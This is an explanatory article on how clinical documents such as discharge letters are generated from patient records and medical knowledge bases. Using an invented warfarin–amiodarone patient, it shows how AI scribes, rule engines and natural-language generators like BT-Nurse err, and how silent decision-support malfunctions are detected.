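# Clinical documents generated from medical knowledge bases: how they are written, what safety requires of them, and how their errors are caught

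## Clinical documents, patient records and medical knowledge bases

A clinical document is a piece of writing about a patient's care that somebody else will act on. Examples include the note a doctor writes after a consultation, the summary a nurse hands over at the end of a shift, the reminder sheet for a clinic appointment, the letter a hospital sends when a patient goes home, and the instructions the patient takes with her. Computers have written some of these documents for decades. The early programs filled in templates. Many newer ones use a *language model*, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. Both kinds of program have to combine facts about one patient with medical knowledge that holds for patients in general.

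### Who acts on a discharge letter

Most readers of a discharge letter never saw the patient in hospital. Her general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) uses it to decide what to prescribe next, and a pharmacist compares its medicine list with the prescription. The patient follows it when taking her tablets, and if she returns to hospital a year later, the admitting doctor may copy her history from it. A wrong dose can therefore pass into the GP's prescribing system, onto the pharmacy's label and into the next hospital's admission note. Because these documents match, their readers have little reason to doubt any of them.

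Errors can also enter a document while a program is writing it. An *AI scribe* (the NHS calls it ambient voice technology) listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, published in July 2026, tested two scribes in simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its note and the other carried 12. They reproduced 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes the interpreter made with the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 made with the clinician's, probably because the scribes could also hear the clinician's original sentence. The sample is small, but the difference is large. The problem is not limited to interpreters, since any program that writes faithfully from a wrong source will produce a wrong document.

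### The example patient

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) and is allergic to penicillin. She takes 5 mg a day of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. During a hospital stay, her doctors start her on amiodarone, which steadies the heart rhythm, and she goes home taking 200 mg of it a day.

Amiodarone interacts with warfarin. It inhibits a liver enzyme, CYP2C9, and so raises the amount of warfarin in the blood, according to amiodarone's *Summary of Product Characteristics* from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator. Doctors track the effect with a blood test, the international normalized ratio (INR), which rises as the blood takes longer to clot.

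Holm, Lindh and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of amiodarone on warfarin anticoagulation*, followed 754 Swedish patients on warfarin who began amiodarone. The share with an INR above 3.0, the top of the intended range, rose from 12% to 37% in the third week, and the share above 4.0 rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. The Specialist Pharmacy Service, which advises NHS staff on medicines, warns that the risk of bleeding increases greatly once the INR passes 5. A third of the Swedish patients had no INR test in the first week.

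So the dangerous weeks can fall after she has left the ward, when the people looking after her know only what the hospital has told them. In parts of England a specialist starts amiodarone and then asks the GP to take over, an arrangement called shared care. Under the *BLMK Shared Care Guideline for Amiodarone* (2020), from the NHS board for Bedfordshire, Luton and Milton Keynes (BLMK ICB), a GP who accepts prescribes the maintenance dose given in the specialist's request, allows for interactions, does the monitoring and reports abnormal results. The GP may also refuse, and has 14 to 21 days to explain why in writing. The Swedish patients' INR peaked in week three, so if the hospital's letter is vague, she could reach that peak before anyone has settled who is responsible for the amiodarone. Under the board's *BCCG and LCCG Amiodarone Share Care Guidelines* (2020), the GP should therefore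 have enough information either to monitor and adjust the dose or to know when to refer her back.

### Two sources for one letter

The *patient record* consists of the coded data (entries from a fixed list, such as diagnosis codes), measurements and free text stored about one patient. A *medical knowledge base* holds knowledge that is true of patients in general, in a form a program can use. It may include a *terminology*, a coded list of medical concepts and their relations, such as SNOMED CT for clinical terms or RxNorm for drugs. It may also include an *ontology*, a formal model of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, and *decision rules*, encoded statements of what to advise when certain facts hold for a patient. For example, if a patient on warfarin starts amiodarone, a rule might advise an early INR test and a lower warfarin dose.

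Here is how the sentences of her letter divide up.

| Sentence in the discharge letter | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "She has atrial fibrillation and is allergic to penicillin." | Patient record |
| "She takes warfarin 5 mg daily." | Patient record |
| "We started amiodarone; she goes home on 200 mg daily." | Patient record |
| "Amiodarone raises the level of warfarin in the blood." | Medical knowledge |
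| "Please check her INR within a week, then weekly until stable, and expect to reduce her warfarin." | Medical knowledge, applied to two facts in her record |
| "Please test her thyroid and liver function every six months." | Medical knowledge, applied to one fact in her record |
| "We chose amiodarone because other drugs were unsuitable." | The cardiologist's reasoning, which may or may not be in the record |

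The GP most needs the sentence about INR, but neither source contains it, because her record doesn't explain what amiodarone does to warfarin and a drug database has no information about her. Even a fact that looks simple can require both sources. According to the MHRA document, 200 mg a day is the maintenance dose, which follows a week at 200 mg three times a day and a week at 200 mg twice a day. Someone who knows this would ask whether she has finished those two weeks, and the answer can only come from her record.

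Medical sources also differ more than the table suggests. The MHRA document recommends reducing warfarin "accordingly", without giving a percentage, and testing more often during and after amiodarone treatment, since the drug's average half-life is 50 days. Holm and colleagues found an average reduction of 25% and, from their own clinical experience, suggest testing every three or four days until the INR settles. UC San Diego Health's *Drug Interactions*, a reference table for clinicians, lists a test every one to two weeks and an eventual cut of 25–50%. An older study, summarised in the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Tips from Other Journals*, involved patients who took about 5 mg of warfarin on average, as she does, and recommended a 30% cut for people on 200 mg of amiodarone. For her, these figures give a new daily dose of between 2.5 mg and 3.75 mg. Individual patients also vary.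 At the peak, 55% of the Swedish patients had cut their dose by more than a quarter, and 3% by more than half. Whoever builds the knowledge base has to choose among these numbers, or leave the dose to the INR results, before the program writes any letters.

### Why a program cannot simply copy the record

In *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022) tested whether the patient-specific half of a document can be copied from the patient's records. They cut 24 discharge summaries from five Japanese hospitals into 772 segments, each carrying one piece of medical meaning, and looked for each segment in the notes from that hospital stay. A program first counted a segment as found if it shared at least half its word pairs with the notes. An expert in language processing and two medical professionals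 then checked the remaining 408 by hand.

The researchers traced 61% of the content to the inpatient notes. The other 39% came from elsewhere, and 87% of the summaries had at least one segment from outside the notes. The 39% is probably a little low, because about a fifth of the segments just under the program's cut-off had no source in the notes, and some of those just above it presumably had none either. The share varied between hospitals from 23% to 60%, which the researchers attribute to differences in record systems. With 24 summaries, the exact percentage matters less than the finding that no hospital's share was near zero.

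Of the outside content, 43% came from the patient's past clinical records and 18% from referral letters. Another 11% had no source document and came from the physician's memory or inference, or from plans for after discharge. That share was 30% in the part of the summary that describes the hospital stay. Diagnoses and statements of probability were more likely than plain descriptions to have no source in the notes.

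Ando and colleagues concluded that fully automatic summaries were infeasible and that a machine draft with human editing suited the task best. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first. They used "inpatient records" to mean only the free-text progress notes, so prescriptions and test results counted as outside material. Most of the missing content was somewhere in the wider patient record, and a program with access to more of that record could find it. Only about 4% of all the text was in no document, but the last row of the table describes this sort of content. The MHRA licence covers amiodarone for atrial fibrillation only when other drugs cannot be used, so the patient's GP may well want to know why she is on it. If the cardiologist explained the reason at the bedside and nobody wrote it down, a better program will not find it.

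### Rule-based generators and language models

A *rule-based generator* writes text from data using explicit rules and templates, with no learned language model. In the medicines section of her letter, the program fills a template's gaps for drug, dose and start date from the prescription. When the warfarin–amiodarone rule applies, it inserts a paragraph that a pharmacist wrote in advance. The program always produces the same text from the same data. However, it can use only the data its rules cover, so it can do little with a page of free-text ward notes.

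A language model can turn those notes into fluent prose, but it can also write fluent sentences that no source supports. Developers often add *retrieval*, in which software finds relevant passages in the record or in reference material and gives them to the model before it writes. The output of either kind of program is a *draft* until a clinician approves it. This approval is called *sign-off*, and the clinician who gives it takes responsibility for the text.

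Rule-based systems and language models now do mostly different work. Rules suit appointment reminders, medicine lists and interaction warnings, where the data are already coded and the wording should not vary. Language models draft visit notes, summaries of long charts, and the narrative parts of discharge letters. Research has moved heavily towards language models. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 113 studies of medical text generation, including 2 from 2018 and 40 from 2024. Transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models, were dominant throughout. Publications are a poor guide to what hospitals use, though, because people have little reason to write papers about templates that have worked for years.

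The best recent figures on actual use come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and early February. Of 1,342 US physicians, 28% reported using AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. This is the survey's closest category to AI scribes, but it is broader, so the share using a scribe may be lower. In a category closer to the discharge letter, 30% used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. Physicians reported their own use, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

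Scribes face a version of the problem that the Japanese researchers studied. *For the record*, a dentistry and healthcare review from September 2026, separates transcription, which only has to be faithful to what people said, from the next step, which requires judging what is relevant and what can safely be left out. *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, a programme page that the English body Health Innovation West Midlands updated in November 2026, describes the effect of these products on cost and safety as "still not well understood".

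### Four classes of error

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) sorted the mistakes of two commercial scribes into four classes that also apply to any other generated clinical text.

An *omission* is a fact that the sources establish and the reader needs, but that the text leaves out. One scribe described an ear examination without recording which ear. In the example letter, listing amiodarone without mentioning the INR would be an omission.

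An *addition* puts in something inappropriate or irrelevant. A scribe wrote that a patient was using a medicine for flare-ups, though the patient had not mentioned any for a while. The letter might state that she had no bleeding in hospital when nobody had asked or looked.

A *wrong output* is an incorrect response, such as the note in which a scribe linked the wrong test to a contrast agent. For her, "amiodarone 200 mg three times daily" would be a wrong output, and a hard one to spot, because it is a real dose from the first week of treatment.

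*Irrelevant or misplaced text* is correct but does not fit the clinical context. One draft discussed at length steroid injections that were irrelevant to the visit. A patient's penicillin allergy would be misplaced if it appeared only halfway through a paragraph about an old chest infection.

Omissions were the most common type of error for both scribes, and Biro and colleagues think they may also be the hardest to notice. A clinician can recognise a false statement when she reads the note, but to notice an omission she has to remember the consultation, perhaps several patients later.

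The second class overlaps with *unsupported statements*, which many papers call hallucinations. An unsupported statement is one that nothing in the sources supports, so the label depends on which sources count. Her record does not contain the statement "Amiodarone raises the level of warfarin in the blood", so a check against the record alone would flag it, although it is true and the GP needs it.

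### Contradicting the patient and contradicting medicine

Two invented sentences from a bad version of her letter show different ways an error can arise. The first is "She has no known drug allergies." This is medically sound and true of many patients, but it contradicts her record, and a GP who relied on it might prescribe penicillin. An AI scribe made a very similar error in the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, recording a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known".

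The other sentence is "Amiodarone weakens the effect of warfarin, so she may need a higher dose." Every fact about the patient is right, but amiodarone strengthens the effect of warfarin. A pharmacist who knew nothing about her could catch the error at once. Even a careful comparison of the letter with her record would miss it, because the record doesn't cover how the two drugs interact.

One case falls between these. "Continue warfarin 5 mg daily, with INR tests at the usual intervals" matches her record, which lists 5 mg as the current dose, and would be ordinary advice for someone stable on warfarin. It is dangerous only because she has just started amiodarone. To catch the error, a reader or program has to consider both prescriptions and their interaction together.

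## How medical knowledge is encoded, and how encodings go wrong

A program can detect that her two prescriptions interact only if it recognises both drugs in her record and somebody has already stored the interaction. It uses terminologies to recognise the drugs, drug databases to look up the interaction, and a decision rule to turn that information into advice for a particular patient.

### Codes for drugs, tests and diagnoses

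Staff might write her anticoagulant as warfarin, Coumadin or "warf 5". A terminology gives all three the same code. RxNorm, the drug terminology of the US National Library of Medicine, uses 11289 for the ingredient warfarin and 703 for amiodarone. It also has a code for each strength and form and links each tablet to its ingredient, so a rule about warfarin can cover every warfarin tablet without listing each one.

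LOINC, from the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana, does the same for tests and measurements. An INR measured in plasma has the code 6301-6, while one measured in whole blood has a different code. A rule that checks for only one code will miss some of her results.

SNOMED CT covers diagnoses, findings, procedures and much else. Its code for atrial fibrillation is 49436004, and its code for allergy to penicillin is 91936005. Its concepts are linked, so a program can work out that atrial fibrillation is a disorder of heart rhythm, or that amoxicillin is a penicillin and should not be given to a patient with that allergy. These links make SNOMED CT an ontology as well as a list. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the National Library of Medicine, links SNOMED CT to other medical terminologies by giving entries with the same meaning a single identifier.

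Medical terminologies are expensive to build. *MedCT*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, traces SNOMED CT back to 1965 and puts its cost at over 100 million dollars. They built a Chinese equivalent much faster by translating SNOMED CT with a language model and correcting the result against real hospital notes. But attaching codes to free text remained hard. On 51 English notes, their specially trained models scored 0.51 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o scored 0.11. The tests date from January 2025, and newer models may well do better.

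Health systems often implement data standards partially or badly, or ignore them, according to *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* (Gatta, Vallati and colleagues, 2020). Even a careful project can mix standard and local terms. *Standardizing Corneal Transplantation Records Using openEHR* (Ferreira, Neto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Portuguese hospital's transplant records were rebuilt, with SNOMED CT used for which eye needed surgery and local terms for the other coded answers on the transplant proposal. A rule written elsewhere could use only the answer about the eye.

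### Interactions and doses

Drug databases record interactions between pairs of drugs, usually with a severity rating. Micromedex, a commercial database, rates interactions as major, moderate or minor. *Burden and Determinants of Drug–Drug Interactions at Hospital Discharge* explains that "major" means the interaction may threaten life or require treatment to prevent serious harm. The rating matters because clinicians dismiss most interaction warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates between 49% and 96%, with a median of 87%. A database that rates too many pairs as serious therefore makes the important warnings easier to miss.

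The entries depend on which source the editors trusted. The FDA's *Cordarone (amiodarone HCl) Tablets*, an older US label for amiodarone, covers only life-threatening rhythms of the heart's lower chambers. An indication check built from it would flag her prescription, although the UK licence can cover atrial fibrillation. Starting doses also differ: the UK schedule reaches 200 mg a day after two weeks, while the review *Amiodarone Therapy* describes four weeks at 200 mg three times a day for controlling heart rate. A dose check based on one schedule could flag a patient who is correctly following the other.

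### The warfarin rule in Arden Syntax

Arden Syntax is a language for writing decision rules that clinicians can read. It is named after Arden Homestead in New York State, where its designers met in 1989. The health-data standards body HL7 now maintains it. Each rule is a file called a Medical Logic Module, divided into named slots. Here is an invented, shortened module for the example patient.

```
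maintenance:
  title:       Early INR test when amiodarone joins warfarin;;
  mlmname:     amiodarone_warfarin_inr;;
  version:     1.0;;
  author:      (name of the pharmacist);;
  date:        2026-12-01;;
  validation:  testing;;
library:
  purpose:     Prevent bleeding when amiodarone raises the INR;;
  citations:   (studies and guidelines behind the advice);;
knowledge:
  type:        data_driven;;
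  data:
    new_amiodarone := event {first prescription, RxNorm 703};
    warfarin       := read last {active prescription, RxNorm 11289};
    inr_booked     := read last {INR request due within 7 days};;
  evoke:       new_amiodarone;;
  logic:
    if exist warfarin and not (exist inr_booked)
      then conclude true;
    endif;
    conclude false;;
  action:
    write "Amiodarone raises the INR in patients on warfarin.
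      Test INR within 7 days, then weekly until stable.
      Expect to reduce the warfarin dose.";;
end:
```

The *evoke* slot holds the trigger, here a first prescription for amiodarone. The *data* slot defines that event and retrieves from the patient record any current warfarin prescription and any INR test due within a week. The *logic* slot checks that the patient takes warfarin and has no test booked. If it concludes "true", the *action* slot produces the message. The maintenance and library slots do nothing when the rule runs. They record, for later editors, who wrote the rule, when, on what evidence, and whether it has passed testing.

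The text inside the curly brackets is the weak point. Arden Syntax standardises everything around it, but a hospital that borrows the module must replace that text with a query to its own database to find the patient's drugs. If the query fails to find her warfarin, perhaps because a doctor recorded it only in free text, the logic concludes "false" and no warning appears. The result looks the same as it would for a patient who doesn't need the warning.

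### The same rule in Clinical Quality Language

Newer standards address the curly brackets problem by specifying the form of the data. FHIR, another HL7 standard, defines common structures for prescriptions, test requests and other parts of a record. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) expresses logic over those structures. A header, left out below, names the FHIR version and the *value sets*, which are lists of codes, such as the codes for all warfarin products.

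```
parameter DraftOrders List<FHIR.MedicationRequest>
context Patient

define "Already taking amiodarone":
  exists ([MedicationRequest: "Amiodarone products"] A
    where A.status = 'active')

define "Starting amiodarone":
  exists (DraftOrders O
    where (O.medication as FHIR.CodeableConcept)
      in "Amiodarone products")
  and not "Already taking amiodarone"

define "Taking warfarin":
  exists ([MedicationRequest: "Warfarin products"] W
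    where W.status = 'active')

define "INR test due within 7 days":
  exists ([ServiceRequest: "INR tests"] T
    where T.status = 'active'
      and FHIRHelpers.ToDateTime(T.occurrence as FHIR.dateTime)
        during Interval[Now(), Now() + 7 days])

define "Advise early INR test":
  "Starting amiodarone"
    and "Taking warfarin"
    and not "INR test due within 7 days"
```

CQL contains the logic but not the delivery. That is the job of CDS Hooks, a standard way for a record system to call an outside service at set moments in a clinician's work. When a doctor is about to sign the amiodarone prescription, the record system sends the service her identifier and the unsigned order. The service runs the rule and returns a "card" for the doctor's screen:

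```
{"cards": [{
  "summary": "Amiodarone with warfarin: test INR within 7 days",
  "indicator": "warning",
  "detail": "Then weekly until stable. Expect to reduce warfarin.",
  "source": {"label": "Example Hospital rule, version 1.0"}
}]}
```

The rule's timing matters for her letter. The rule excludes people already taking amiodarone so that it doesn't interrupt the doctor at every repeat prescription. It therefore fires when she first gets the drug on the ward, but not when another doctor signs her discharge prescription two weeks later. CDS Hooks has a separate hook for discharge, and the hospital would need a version of the rule for it that checks whether the patient recently started the drug, instead of checking for a new order.

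### Whole guidelines as programs

The steps in a guideline can depend on one another, as when a doctor should try one drug, wait six weeks, repeat a test and then choose between two other drugs. In the 1990s several research groups designed languages for encoding such sequences. The Guideline Interchange Format (GLIF), from Columbia, Harvard and Stanford, represented a guideline as a flowchart of decisions and actions. PROforma, from the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, built guidelines from plans, decisions, actions and requests for information, with each decision based on weighing the arguments for and against each option. Asbru, from Vienna and Stanford, focused on timing, such as how long a treatment should last and what it should have achieved by then.

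PROforma reached commercial software, but none of the three became a routine part of hospital systems. Gatta and colleagues report that real use of computer-readable guidelines has been limited, mostly because clinicians neither understood nor trusted the underlying models. The work involved probably also played a part. Somebody has to translate every branch of the guideline, connect each one to local data, and do much of this again when the guideline changes. A single rule about two drugs takes far less work to maintain, which may be why hospitals have thousands of alerts and few complete guidelines in code.

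### Who writes the rules and keeps them current

Clinical experts usually decide what a rule should advise, and specialists often called knowledge engineers write the code. The evidence behind the advice varies in strength, and many guideline bodies grade it with the GRADE system. There is only weak support for adding a specific dose cut to the warfarin rule. Holm and colleagues had no data on the amiodarone dose, and they included only patients who had collected amiodarone at least three times over five months or more, which excluded anyone who stopped early because of bleeding. They cite a study of 43 patients whose warfarin dose was 44% below its starting level after seven weeks but only 19% below after a year. No single percentage would suit both dates, so "expect to reduce" is the safer wording.

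Sources change after the author has used them. Every page of the older US label carries the notice "This label may not be the latest approved by FDA", but a number copied from it into a database loses that notice. Terminologies also change. Regular releases of SNOMED CT and RxNorm add codes and retire others, while old records keep the codes they were written with.

Hospitals also make their own changes, often for good reasons such as a shortage of staff or equipment. Shared libraries can limit the resulting drift. The openEHR community, which maintains an open standard for health records, runs one called the Clinical Knowledge Manager. Ferreira and colleagues searched it before building anything new, then used some of its models unchanged, adapted others and created one of their own for details of eye surgery. The hospital may have to revisit each adaptation when the shared version changes.

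### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

In February 2013 a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was demonstrating an alert in the hospital's record system. Because amiodarone often disturbs the thyroid, the alert suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. He opened several test patients who met these conditions, but no alert appeared.

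*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces the fault to November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their alerts continued. New patients got 7099, which the rule did not include. Because the alert applied only after a year of treatment, the fault had no visible effect in its first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as earlier patients stopped the drug and new ones replaced them.

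The team estimated how many alerts should have appeared by fitting a line to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for weekends and long-term growth. They expected 33,293 and counted 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The missing tests could also matter for bleeding, since an overactive thyroid makes patients more sensitive to warfarin, according to the review *Atrial fibrillation*. If a program used this rule to write discharge letters, the letters for new amiodarone patients would lack the thyroid sentence but otherwise look normal.

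Wright and colleagues then graphed all 201 active alerts and found another that had stopped firing, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead. Somebody had added conditions on sex and smoking status without specifying which values should match, so the rule always came out false. The alert did not fire for 850 days, and by the model's estimate 176,708 alerts were missed. The manual change log recorded neither the edit nor its later removal. The automatic log was also faulty, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had looked like.

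Two other faults produced too many alerts. A software upgrade caused the system to suggest mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, a drug classification service restarted and stopped identifying any drug as an antiplatelet (a drug, such as aspirin, that stops blood cells clumping), so the system advised doctors to start aspirin-like drugs for patients already taking them. Users reported both problems quickly, but the classification fault took 19 days to fix. The hospital had no similar source of reports about missing alerts.

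The team also surveyed hospital executives in charge of clinical computing. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed changes to codes or data fields, and eighteen blamed upgrades to the record system. Twenty-four had learned of faults from users, but only nine from ongoing tests. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and those who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so the 93% is not a national rate. Silent faults were probably undercounted because users often don't notice them.

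Small errors in code lists can have similar effects. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a value set that included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the rest of the body. Some faults produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

### Recent malfunctions

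Better management has not removed the problem. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes an interruptive alert, which clinicians must respond to before continuing. The alert had gone through a phased design process with several committees, but it fired 1,866 times in five days and clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time. The organisation withdrew it within ten days. The paper identifies gaps in testing, committee review and monitoring.

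*Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) found eight malfunctions in one alert about blood pressure in kidney disease. Most came from errors in the alert's original concept or in how it was built. The example rule has an error in its concept. If the patient already has a routine INR test booked for next Thursday, the rule produces no alert, and her doctor gets no advice about weekly tests or a lower warfarin dose. The code does what its author intended, but the author should have suppressed only the reminder to book a test.

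Zhao, Wang and Afra (2025), in *A two-phase framework leveraging user feedback and systemic validation*, followed a commercial system in 14 Canadian hospitals for two years. They found seven types of malfunction and an overall rate below 2%, with more malfunctions during upgrades of the record system. This is more reassuring than the Boston survey, but that survey asked whether a site had ever had a fault, and a site can have one every year while nearly all its alerts work.

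### Finding the faults

Test patients are the most direct check. These are invented records in the live system for which staff already know the right answer. For the example rule, a useful set might be:

| Test patient | Correct result | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| On warfarin, first amiodarone prescription, no INR booked | Advice appears | Broken rule or missing warfarin code |
| Same patient, routine INR due in five days | Advice on dose and weekly tests still appears | The design error above |
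| First amiodarone prescription, no warfarin | No advice | Condition on warfarin ignored |
| On both drugs for a year, repeat prescription | No advice | Repeat mistaken for a new start |

Staff need to write new prescriptions for test patients after every terminology update. In Boston, a test patient prescribed amiodarone before November 2009 would still have had code 40, and the alert would have appeared as usual. Wright and colleagues also recommend retesting existing rules after any change, having someone other than the rule's author do the testing, and using tools that show which rules depend on a code before anyone changes it.

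Firing-rate monitoring can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. Staff plot how often each alert appears and investigate sudden changes. This worked for the lead alert, which stopped abruptly while similar alerts for other ages continued. The fault in the amiodarone alert would have been much harder to spot, because the alert's firing rate fell gradually over years.

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, used this approach on about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, looking for ones whose frequency at least doubled or halved within six months. They concentrated on the alerts that clinicians overrode most, which is a sensible way to reduce interruptions. But an alert that has stopped appearing cannot be overridden, so it would never rank near the top.

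The main example was an alert about isolating infectious patients, whose frequency rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Around that time the clinic had replaced universal masking for COVID-19 with a policy of protecting high-risk patients, and the alert no longer fitted how the wards worked. Test patients would not have revealed the mismatch, because the rule still worked as specified. The team learned the reason by interviewing people who worked with the alert.

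## Documents written by rules and ontologies

A decision rule like the warfarin one produces a single message, but a program that writes a whole document has to choose which facts to include, put them in order and word them. Before language models, developers wrote rules for each of these steps. Most of the tests described below took place before 2014, so they don't show what computers can write today, but clinics still use some of the techniques.

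### How BT-Nurse turned monitor readings into sentences

Neonatal intensive care units collect far more data about each baby than staff can read. At the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, a record system called Badger stored several channels of monitor readings every second, and nurses added hourly measurements, drugs, equipment settings and notes on care. Staff could see the readings as graphs beside the cot. But an earlier study, cited in *Using Natural Language Generation Technology to Improve Information Flows* by Hunter, Gatt and colleagues, found that junior staff, who give most of the immediate care, spent only about 5% of their time looking at such displays.

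BabyTalk, a project at the universities of Aberdeen and Edinburgh, tried presenting the data as text. One of its programs, BT-Nurse, summarised a baby's care over a 12-hour nursing shift. Hunter, Freer and colleagues describe it in *BT-Nurse* as a pipeline in which each step works on the previous step's results. All the steps share one ontology of events on the ward, such as drug doses and changes in heart rate.

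*Data translation* converts Badger's entries into the terms of the ontology. Most entries were already coded. For free text, BT-Nurse used simple parsing and keywords. For example, it turned a nurse's note that a bolus of sodium chloride was infusing into a drug administration, with sodium chloride as the drug and infusion as the method.

*Pre-processing* fills gaps in the data. Staff don't always record when they put in a baby's breathing tube, for example, so BT-Nurse estimated the time from the hourly ventilator observations.

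*Signal analysis* removes readings that come from a sensor problem rather than the baby's condition. It then picks out short events, such as a sudden fall in heart rate or blood oxygen, and longer trends, including uneventful ones such as "within normal range".

*Data interpretation* applies medical knowledge as if–then rules, which the team drew up with a consultant neonatologist and a senior neonatal nurse. The rules estimate each event's importance, combine events into broader conditions (such as respiratory acidosis, in which poor breathing makes the blood too acidic) and link causes to effects.

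*Document planning* selects the content and arranges it. The section on the baby's current status had a fixed layout that the program filled in. For the section on events during the shift, the planner chose a few of the most important events and built a paragraph around each one.

*Microplanning and realisation* produce the English text. Rules match each event to a verb and merge related facts into one sentence, then a software library, SimpleNLG, handles the grammar. *Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, 2025) illustrates these last steps with a weather forecast. The planner marks two facts, a low chance of rain and increasing cloud, as a contrast. The wording rules express the low chance of rain as "staying dry" and the contrast as "but".

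The example patient's letter would need little signal analysis, but the other steps would apply. Translation would match her prescriptions to codes for amiodarone and warfarin. If nobody had entered the date she started amiodarone, pre-processing might recover it from the ward's record of doses given. Interpretation would run the warfarin rule, and the planner would have to put the request for an INR test where a busy GP would see it.

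### What the nurses reported

The team tested BT-Nurse on the ward for two months. Towards the end of selected shifts, the program wrote a summary from the live record in under a minute, and a nurse who was going off duty or taking over read it at the cot. The nurse said whether it was understandable, accurate and helpful, and could add comments. In 165 trials, each with one nurse judging one summary, 54 of the unit's 93 nurses judged 148 summaries of 31 babies.

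| The summary was... | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 90.3% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Accurate | 70.3% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Helpful | 58.8% | 33.3% | 7.9% |

Seventy per cent is a low score for accuracy in a clinical document. The 5.5% who disagreed amounts to nine trials, and seven of those involved nurses who had just spent the shift with the baby and so were best placed to spot a mistake. (The difference between the two groups of nurses was not statistically significant.)

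The comments are more informative than the ratings. The researchers split the comments into 237 segments, each about one aspect of a summary. Of the 185 segments about content, 109 noted something missing and 46 noted something incorrect. Nurses called a summary inaccurate in only nine trials, so many who noticed an error probably still chose "neutral" or "agree".

Many of the missing items were ones the team had never tried to include. BT-Nurse covered only breathing and circulation, two of the ten body systems that nurses report on, so it left out feeding. Even excluding these items, requests for more content were much more common than requests for less. One nurse pointed out that a very small baby had a size 2.0 breathing tube. The rules never reported tube size because it is usually unimportant, and nobody had written an exception for babies like this one, for whom it mattered.

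Some of the incorrect content came from errors in the patient record, but most came from bugs. For example, some summaries listed problems that staff had already dealt with, because the program read a database table incorrectly. Only 11 segments concerned the language, and most of those were matters of personal taste.

One nurse wrote that the program had picked up a change in heart rate she had missed. But the trial measured opinions, not the babies' care, and it had no human text for comparison because nurses on this unit did not write detailed shift reports. Hunter and colleagues called BT-Nurse a proof of concept and concluded that it needed to be more accurate before routine use.

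### The decision experiment with BT-45

Researchers gave an earlier BabyTalk program, BT-45, a more demanding test by examining whether staff made better decisions after reading its summaries of about 45 minutes of data. *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, by Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, reports an experiment with 35 doctors and nurses, although the staff groups listed by Hunter, Gatt and colleagues add up to 31.

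The experiment used 24 scenarios from real babies' data. Each participant saw eight as graphs, eight as summaries written by clinical experts and eight as BT-45 summaries. They had three minutes per scenario to tick the actions they would take from a list of 18. The experts had already marked each action as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral. A participant's score was the share of the appropriate actions they ticked minus the share of the inappropriate actions they ticked. In one scenario, four actions were appropriate and 12 were inappropriate, so someone who ticked two appropriate actions and one inappropriate action would score 0.50 minus 0.08, or 0.42.

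The average score was 0.39 with the experts' text, 0.34 with BT-45 and 0.33 with the graphs. BT-45's text was therefore about as useful as the graphs that staff already had, and less useful than a good human summary. The experts had deliberately left out medical interpretation, so their advantage probably came from how they chose and arranged the facts. But nobody could write such summaries routinely, because some in an earlier study had taken several hours.

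BT-45 did as well as the experts in scenarios where the baby needed treatment such as suction or blood pressure support. It did much worse where the right action was to adjust the monitoring equipment, scoring 0.22 against the experts' 0.59. Its rules gave low importance to readings caused by faulty sensors, which makes sense when a baby is ill but hides the fault when the sensor needs adjusting. It also did worse when the right action was to do nothing. In those cases a reader needs to know that the baby has been stable throughout, and BT-45 was poor at describing a whole period.

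Some faults came from leaving out steps in a sequence. One summary reported that a baby's blood oxygen reading had fallen to 8.1 and later that it had fallen to 9.3. The reading did fall both times, but the program had left out the rise in between because it had correctly classified it as a sensor error. Readers complained that the text made no sense.

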